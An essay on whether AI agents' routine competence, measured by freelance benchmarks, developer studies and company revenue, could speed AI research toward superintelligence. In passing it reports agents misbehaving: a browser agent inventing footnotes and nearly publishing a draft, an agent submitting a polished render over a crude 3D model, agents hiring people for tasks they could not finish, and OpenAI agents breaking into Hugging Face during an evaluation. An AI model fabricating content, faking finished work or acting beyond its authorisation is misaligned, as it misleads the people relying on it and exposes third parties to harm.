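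The best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects when the test came out in October 2025. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Part of the rise came from a better set-up, which gave the later agents up to 24 hours, more professional software, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out.

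With a 15.8% success rate, delegating a typical project to Fable 5 could easily lose money. If it succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones, the expected saving is about $95 on an average project and $32 on the median project, which cost $200. The evaluators allowed it to spend up to $150 per project, and the client would still have to check the result. A client who knew which projects suited the agent would do much better. The early successes were mostly in a few areas, such as sound effects, logos, report writing and data retrieval.

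Checking these projects is expensive, and an automatic judge could not replace human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety tuned a judge to agree with them on earlier AI models, but it passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while people passed 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. Anyone who opened the 3D model could see this, but the judge was poor at using the software needed to inspect the files.

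The RLI also gives a result that bears directly on task length. Agents' success did not fall as the time a professional needed increased, and if anything it rose slightly. The Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons don't suit this kind of work. Comparing different tests gives a similar impression. Brand and Burnham set GDPval and the RLI beside APEX-Agents, a test for investment bankers' analysts, consultants and corporate lawyers:

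| Test | Work | Average human time | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Analysis among messy files, many of them irrelevant | 2 hours | 30% |
| GDPval | Self-contained office tasks, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74% |
| RLI | Freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | 29 hours | 4% |

The scores don't measure quite the same thing, since APEX-Agents uses an AI grader with a list of required facts. But the two-hour tasks were clearly not the easiest, perhaps partly because of the messy files.

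In February 2026 a researcher at Epoch AI ran a less formal test by giving agents three tasks from his own job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that he couldn't use any of the results. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters, but many of its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from supplied data, but after about 40 comments from him the article still had so many small faults that he would rather have started again.

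The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Substack, a newsletter service, and to Epoch's website. This takes him about two hours, and he calls most of it boring grunt work. Claude had trouble copying and pasting. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text to Substack but invented the footnotes, and at one point it held the cursor over the button that would publish the draft to more than 10,000 subscribers. He gave even odds that agents would be able to do the whole task by mid-2028.

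So a task can be routine for a person and still be beyond an agent, though the March objection could leave the impression that anything that doesn't take cleverness is easy for agents, or soon will be. In these tests, agents lost money for their users mostly by being careless, misusing software or not knowing things that any employee would know. The tests used early-2026 models, and agents have improved since.

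Anson Ho had already explained the last of these problems in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025), using email as an example. In 2025, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about an hour, models could write a good email faster than any person. But they had no information about what had been said in a meeting or which opportunities the sender would want to pursue. Providing it might mean recording much of people's working lives.

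### Faster coding, and what came of it

Graded tasks show what an agent could save, but not whether people save anything in practice. Most of the evidence on actual savings comes from programmers.

In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI. The developers believed AI had sped them up, and overestimated its effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

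METR (2026) describes a second experiment, which began that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first study and by 4% for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. AI saves the most time on tasks like these, so the true speed-up was probably larger.

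Technical workers report smaller gains from AI in the value of their work than in their speed, however. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but when METR asked about the value of their work, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in one hour that would once have taken her 20. She would never have spent 20 hours on it, because it is worth only as much to her as two hours of her usual work. She therefore produces twice as much value in that hour, even though she built the dashboard 20 times as fast.

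Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know how wrong such estimates can be, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better data over a longer period, from a single software company. It analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers over 28 months. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using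 AI, and allowed for general trends by comparing them with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed.

Output per developer did not nearly double until April 2026, ten months after the order. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, then kept growing with experience. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain, and the additional pull requests were larger than before. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that the company later had to undo. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The company also paid for unlimited use and encouraged experiments, and the researchers consider its results closer to an upper bound than to an average.

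The extra work fell on reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests. Automatic reviewers soon covered more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. In the delegation rule's terms, the company kept v low partly by checking less. That may have been sensible, since the number of fixes didn't rise, but some faults take longer to appear than the study lasted. Each review may also take more effort when the code is AI-written. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

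More code doesn't necessarily mean more software that people use, and He and colleagues caution that the number of pull requests is only a proxy for productivity.

In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives by the economist Nick Bloom and colleagues, most firms reported little measurable impact from AI so far. Upwork, which Bloom advises, quotes him on the finding.

Revenue at the AI companies has meanwhile grown extremely fast. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025, and Axios reported in September 2026 that it was close to $70 billion. Reuters reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by 12, so it matches a full year's revenue only if customers keep paying at the same rate. The two 2026 figures come from unnamed sources rather than audited accounts, and neither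 measures profit.

### Earnings as a measure of capability

One sensible argument for treating revenue as evidence of what AI can do is that customers spend their own money on their own problems, and a high benchmark score is no use to them if the product doesn't work. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that revenue was probably the most reliable trend for forecasting when AI would automate remote work, meaning all jobs people can do from home.

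He estimated how much revenue that would take. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of GDP and remote jobs about 46% of wages, which comes to $7.4 trillion a year. He multiplied this by four to cover the whole world, which gives about $30 trillion, then reduced it to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer remote jobs. The reported revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic add up to about $135 billion, or 0.7% of the $20 trillion. They would have to double a little over seven times to reach it.

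The threshold assumes that AI companies could charge about as much as people earn for the same work. If competition pushed the price down to a tenth of the human wage, AI could do all of the world's remote work for $2 trillion. Revenue also leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that gain at $172 billion a year for users of generative AI in the United States. A model could therefore become much more capable and useful while its developer's revenue stayed the same.

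According to Erdil's figures, by early 2025 AI companies earned about $10,000 a year for each top-end AI chip or its equivalent. That amount hadn't grown since ChatGPT's release, even though models had become much better, so all the growth in revenue had come from running more chips. Erdil also extrapolated the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of these chips. A commenter objected that Nvidia's sales measure what companies spend on AI, not what they get from it.

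Revenue may instead mostly reflect how much routine work customers hand over and how easily they can check it. The company that He and colleagues studied fits this view quite well. Its developers gained more as they used AI more, and the researchers couldn't separate the effects of three generations of models, though they didn't know which model each developer was using. Gains were largest in newer code and nearly absent in the oldest. These results look more like people learning what to delegate than models crossing some threshold of intelligence.

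But better models clearly matter too. On the RLI, Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 under a similar set-up. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. It found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks, with little evidence of sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks. If so, growing revenue probably reflects growing competence at a wide range of ordinary work.

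Money also influences which abilities models acquire. Epoch AI's essay notes that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. That makes programming a market of about $226 billion in wages, nine times as large as writing. The size of this market gives AI companies good reason to train models on programming first, even if code weren't easy to check. Agents may be good at valuable work because its value led companies to train them for it, so their earnings from that work are weaker evidence of general ability than they would be without the training.

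### The part that agents can't do

Low earnings are weak evidence of low ability, because a job may depend on the one part of it that agents can't do. If agents make a share a of the work s times as fast and people do the rest as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a / s)

If agents did 90% of a job instantly, people could get through ten times as much of it. At 99% they could get through 100 times as much, and at 100% human time would no longer limit output. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the last few percent, so a long period of disappointing results could come shortly before a very large change.

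Suppose AI makes coding three times as fast, but coding is only 40% of the work of producing a new version of a program. The other 60%, which includes deciding what to build, testing it, reviewing it and waiting for other people, takes as long as before. A company could then release new versions only about 36% more often.

In the job at Epoch AI, the limiting part would keep changing. If Claude became better than the staff at preparing questions for podcast guests, the limit would become asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. The researcher didn't expect to lose his job once agents could do all three of his test tasks. Some agents have already tried to get past such limits by hiring people. In *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026), Upwork's chief executive said that clients' agents had been posting job advertisements for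 tasks they couldn't finish, so far without much success.

Weak company results support the March objection if the missing part is usually a new idea. In the cases above, it was more often a review, some context or the ability to operate a program. Some of these problems may disappear without agents becoming more inventive. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Clients seem to be spending more on the human share of these projects, but that doesn't show how much of the human work depends on cleverness.

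### Defining AGI by what it earns

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize rejects a similar definition as a measure of intelligence. OpenAI's definition is still useful in practice, because the effect of AI on jobs depends on how much paid work AI can do.

But because the charter's definition uses the word "most", a system could meet it by beating people at bookkeeping, customer support, routine programming and a few hundred similar occupations, without ever making a discovery. Meeting the definition would therefore not show that the system was a superintelligence.

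The definition also changes over time unless it fixes a date for measuring value. When agents make a kind of work cheap, its share of the economy's spending falls, and the share that goes to work only people can do may rise. A system could do most of what was economically valuable in 2025 and, because it made that work cheap, less than half of what was economically valuable in 2035.

Profit is an even worse measure of intelligence. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems that could earn about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies announced new terms requiring an independent expert panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

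Suppose an agent that only converted files made a profit of $1 for every hour of human work it replaced. It would make $100 billion after replacing 100 billion hours, which is what 50 million people work in a year at 2,000 hours each, and it would need no new ideas to do so. A superintelligence, on the other hand, could fail the $100 billion test if its developer gave it away or had to sell it at cost because a competitor had an equally good system.

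High profits would show that customers wanted something very much and couldn't get it more cheaply elsewhere. Companies would also spend those profits on more chips and research, which could indirectly lead to superintelligence.

### Discoveries that earn little

A system that made rare discoveries might earn very little. Erdős offered $500 for settling the unit distance problem, less than the $600 that an average RLI project cost its client. A system that solved one $500 problem a week would earn $26,000 a year. The Clay Institute offers prizes of $1 million, but only for a handful of problems.

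Prizes understate what a theorem is worth, but the benefit mostly goes to people other than those who proved it, because anyone can use a theorem without paying. At least five later papers built on the idea in OpenAI's unit distance proof, and none of them added to OpenAI's sales. Discoveries that a company can patent may earn far more, but a new drug needs years of trials before it earns anything, and until then the system that found it could look less valuable than one that answers customers' emails.

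Claude Fable 5 shows how far apart the two kinds of achievement can be. In July 2026, a mathematician working with it found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem specialists had failed to solve for decades. In RLI results from the same month, it failed about 84% of freelance projects. One of these was to redesign an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Evaluators judged its version much better than earlier models' but still unprofessional because of the prongs.

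## 2026: whether routine competence can reach superintelligence by speeding up AI research

AI companies sell agents' routine work to customers and also use it to build their next models. Agents that never have a new idea could therefore help bring about superintelligence indirectly. They write and debug the code for experiments, so researchers can test more ideas in a year. Revenue from the agents also helps pay for more chips, which allow larger models and more experiments. If superintelligence requires an idea that nobody has had yet, researchers or a later model might find it sooner.

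Suppose researchers working at their 2024 pace would need 20 years to find that idea. If agents doubled the speed of all the necessary research, finding it would take ten years, and if they made the research five times as fast, it would take four. But if most of the 20 years is thinking that agents can't help with, the wait would shrink much less.

People often describe this route as a loop where better AI makes research more productive and more productive research makes better AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a risk analysis from October, notes that such a loop need not run away, because better AI may not help with the work that limits progress, and more research may not produce better AI. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress can also be fast without being self-amplifying, and a self-amplifying loop can begin before anyone sees progress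 accelerate.

### The part that stays slow

The formula for a partly automated job applies to research too, with f as the share that agents do s times as fast:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If f is 0.5, research can't become more than twice as fast, even if agents do their half instantly. If agents do 80% of the work ten times as fast, the speed-up is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic encountered this limit when Claude began writing most of the company's code and human review became the slowest step.

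The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before. In practice, people change the mix when part of it becomes cheap. A researcher who used to think for a day before writing one experiment might now have agents write ten and see which works. Economists often represent such trade-offs with a Cobb–Douglas function:

research output = (amount of code)^β × (amount of other work)^(1 − β)

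Here β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before they had agents. If β is 0.5 and researchers produce eight times as much code with the same amount of other work, their output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If research instead needed code and other work in a fixed mix, coding eight times as fast would raise output by a factor of only 1.8.

Limited computing power reduces the gain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to final training runs. If researchers already have more experiments than their chips can run, writing the next one faster doesn't help much. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's horizon paper, quotes a rough rule from Greenblatt:

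research speed-up = (speed-up of people's work)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

With the same chips, people would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research.

### Insight or iteration

Some people expect only a small speedup because they think progress depends on new concepts. One participant in an early-2026 discussion of Opus 4.6's task horizon expected AI to speed up the path to superintelligence by a factor of 1.5 to 2, not 10. The participant thought the important insights come only when a determined person thinks about a problem for a very long time. In the participant's view, language models were useful for bringing up known concepts, and preparing an argument to present to one could reveal holes in the argument. But when asked to develop a speculative idea, the models tended to fall back on something familiar.

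A programmer reported something similar from product development. Agents let the programmer's team test more ideas at a lower cost, but the team wasn't coming up with great ones any faster.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, takes the opposite view of AI research, arguing that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already very good at this. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

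These two accounts differ more about what is still missing than about ordinary research. Anthropic accepts that rare ideas exist, and that good judgment might not come from more computing power and data. If superintelligence needs one more idea like the transformer, a company could automate nearly all of its present work and still have to wait for that idea.

In *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, Wyeth called the case for a large speed-up "subtly circular". He agreed in 2025 that AI research looks much like rapid trial and error. Anyone who already believes that trial and error leads to AGI will expect coding agents to bring it sooner. But Wyeth did not believe that blind iteration on the existing approach would lead to AGI, so the argument gave him no reason to change his mind. He also asked why METR's trend did not already include agents' help, since programmers had been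 using AI during the period it covered.

A commenter replied that the argument rests on evidence, because in about five years this kind of research had turned machines that couldn't talk into machines that could write programs and give advice. This answers the charge of circularity well, since past success is a reason to expect more. But it doesn't show that iteration will reach superintelligence. Measuring the speed of research can't show that either, because research could go twice as fast and still stop short of superintelligence.

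Wyeth's question about the trend is harder to answer. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, but agents contributing more to AI research and companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning could explain the change equally well.

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model treats coding and research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile questions and experiments, as separate abilities. Its first milestone is an automated coder, an AI that can take over all of a company's coding. In early 2026, the model's threshold for this milestone was a coding horizon of 3.3 working years. One user who lowered the threshold to a month got a forecast of August 2028 for the milestone. In the model, gains in research speed are modest until coding is fully automated, and after that much depends on research taste.

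Research taste matters most when each experiment takes a lot of compute. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 large experiments a year, and one in 20 leads to an improvement. It gets five improvements a year, however fast its agents write the code. A researcher whose experiments worked one time in five would get 20 improvements from the same chips.

### What eight times the code is worth

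Anthropic reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code instead of its quality. Kwa tried to work out what the figure implies for research. He presents the results as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

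He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that agents help only with code, and that people divide their time sensibly. The Cobb–Douglas function then gives an overall speed-up of 2.8. The speed-up stays close to 3 even if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than that function assumes. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would write eight times as much code only if coding had become more than 20 times as fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. If it is a very good substitute, they would now spend nearly all their time coding, at about four times the old speed.

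It is harder to tell whether the new code is as useful as the old. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, although that estimate is very uncertain. People also make things they would once have skipped, such as a diagram of all of a project's dependencies.

One of Kwa's METR colleagues suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as human code for the same function, and that half of it might have very little value. Eight times the code would then amount to less than three times as much useful code. The table applies Greenblatt's rule to each set of assumptions, with computing power unchanged:

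| Assumption about the new code | Speed-up of researchers' work | Speed-up of research |
|---|---|---|
| As useful as the old code | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code | 2.3 to 2.7 | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| The same, and AI code is 1.8 times as long | 1.8 to 2.1 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| AI code is 1.5 times as long, and half has little value | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Kwa's central estimate for researchers' own work is about 2.5, which implies about 1.7 for research as a whole. Another critic thought most of the additional code was probably for products such as Claude Code. Writing that code may be profitable, but it doesn't advance research directly. If so, even the last row could be too high. On the other hand, Kwa's method counts only agents' help with code.

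### The companies' own measures

Anthropic's staff give higher estimates than Kwa does. In a March 2026 survey of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. In its April system card for the model, the company said AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the overall pace of its progress. In August it still didn't believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

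A month later Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that an AI leads a task if it does most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, meaning it does large parts under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

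*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the rating. Outsiders have not yet checked whether Claude rates its own contribution fairly.

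A rise from under 1% to 26% can be consistent with a company's research not yet being twice as fast. Suppose the percentages are shares of working time, and agents make the 26% they lead ten times as fast, make the next 64% twice as fast, and don't help with the last 10%. The work would then take about 45% as long as before, so people would work 2.2 times as fast. By Greenblatt's rule, research as a whole would be only about 1.6 times as fast.

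In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' time for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent might also spend eight hours on a task that takes a person one hour.

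The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company had also acquired many more chips.

Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced was high-level planning. That alone is weak evidence about research taste, because deciding to abandon a project takes one sentence, while its code may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

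### Whether agents are acquiring taste

Agents have become much better at research tasks where someone else sets the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 sped it up by a factor of about 3 on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview by a factor of about 52 in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

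In another experiment, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They had to close as much as possible of the gap between the weak model's performance and the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

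The agents proposed and designed every experiment themselves, which is more than routine execution. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. This fits the pattern of agents being inventive when they can measure their progress.

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgment more directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether each model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

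Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, so a model could win 64% of these comparisons and still have worse judgment than the researchers on an ordinary day. The increase from one model to the next is more informative, because it suggests that models are getting better at small decisions. Anthropic argues that models may acquire taste as they acquired other abilities they once lacked, such as explaining jokes. But when models designed evaluations in METR's November tests, METR judged none of them useful, and deciding what is worth measuring is a large part of taste.

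Agents could greatly speed up research without developing research taste. If choosing directions takes 5% of researchers' time and agents do everything else instantly, the bottleneck formula allows researchers' work to go 20 times as fast. By Greenblatt's rule, that would make research overall about five times as fast with the same chips. The people choosing directions would then have far more influence, because agents would quickly carry out their ideas, good or bad.

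### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the loop must be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

Suppose that a model one point better on the index raises a company's research effort by a fraction r. Past data suggest that 1% more effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, so the same result takes about 1% less computing power. A 1% gain in efficiency in turn raises the index by about 0.065 points. One extra point therefore leads to another 6.5 × r points, and the loop sustains itself if

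6.5 × r > 1

or if each point adds more than about 15% to research effort.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold gain from Anthropic's survey and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so each point added about 9%. At that strength, a gain of one point leads to a further 0.59 points, then 0.34, and so on. The total approaches about 2.4 points, so the feedback makes progress faster but doesn't keep it accelerating.

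Even 9% is probably too high, because the survey covered people's output, while research effort in the calculation also includes computing power. Kwa estimates that AI has made research as a whole 1.8 times as fast if all the new code is counted. If that is right, each of the 16 points added less than 4%, about a quarter of what the loop needs.

But an average over more than a year can hide a recent increase. Code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025 and eight times by the second quarter of 2026, so the latest points have probably added more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect is growing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their inputs are rough, and companies publish almost nothing about how much they spend running agents for research.

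The loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then weaken. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computing power. If agents make one of them 52 times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls by only 49%, because the other process still uses as much as before. Some algorithms are also close to their theoretical limit, and one that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only double it. Either effect could help to explain why agents have achieved very strong results on single tasks while the public records in algorithm optimisation have stayed flat.

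### Chips that routine work helps to buy

More computing power would speed up research even if agents stopped improving. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's rule, this alone makes research about 1.6 times as fast after a year, which is nearly as large as the speedup from coding agents so far in the most favourable row of the table. If computing power grew eightfold over two years and researchers worked 3.5 times as fast by the end, research would be about five times as fast.

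Agents can earn money for chips without having new ideas, so the commercial value that the March objector conceded is also part of a route to superintelligence. That part is smaller than AI companies' fast-growing revenue might suggest, because investors betting on future models still pay for most of what the companies spend, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. If sales of agents disappointed those investors, funding for chips could shrink long before any technical limit mattered.

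Money also can't remove every obstacle quickly. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and chips need electricity. If many improvements to algorithms work only in very large models, a company could not make up for a shortage of chips simply by having agents write better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements helped most at large scale.

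Some important ideas can be tested without large-scale experiments. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer with a model that trained in three and a half days on eight chips. That was the largest model in the paper, and its advantage was already clear. Agents could test many ideas of that size with little compute for each, but the hard part would be coming up with a good one.

### Practice outside the data centre

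All these estimates concern the speed of AI research. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that even fully automating that research would not quickly produce superintelligence in other fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Automated researchers in a data centre would use tests to improve their models, which would get better at the tests without getting much better at the work the tests are meant to represent.

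Reed first observes that models become good at what they practise. Programming is unusual because the text programmers write is the work itself. Training data includes plenty of commentary on running a company or negotiating a treaty, but few step-by-step records of people doing it and how it turned out. Learning more efficiently doesn't help where there is no relevant data.

Reed doesn't think simulation can fill this gap. The automated researchers couldn't check whether their simulated customers behaved like real ones, and people often reveal what they want only when they have to choose. Even programming tests can mislead. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, the set of real bug fixes.

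One objection is that automated researchers might invent an AI that learns on the job as quickly as a capable person, then release it to learn everything else. Reed replies that the researchers could not tell which learning method was best without testing candidates on a varied set of real problems. This seems too strong, because researchers can test some kinds of learning without customers, using mathematics or the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, though these are small.

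AI companies also have plenty of contact with the outside world, since millions of people use their models and many of those uses leave a record of what worked. Reed accepts that superintelligence is possible, and expects it to come slowly, through deployment in real businesses. If he is right, the routine work that agents do for customers matters even more to the indirect route, because it gives models practice they can't get in a data centre. The dispute is then mainly about how long the process takes and which abilities arrive first.

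### Harm without superintelligence

Some catastrophic harms would require only long, competent execution, so defenders will need to deal with agents capable of causing them whether or not AI ever becomes superintelligent. A large automated cyberattack is the clearest example, since agents are already good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important systems within weeks, in a programme meant to get them fixed. It also reports that repairing them had become slower than finding them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in August it restricted work on Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.
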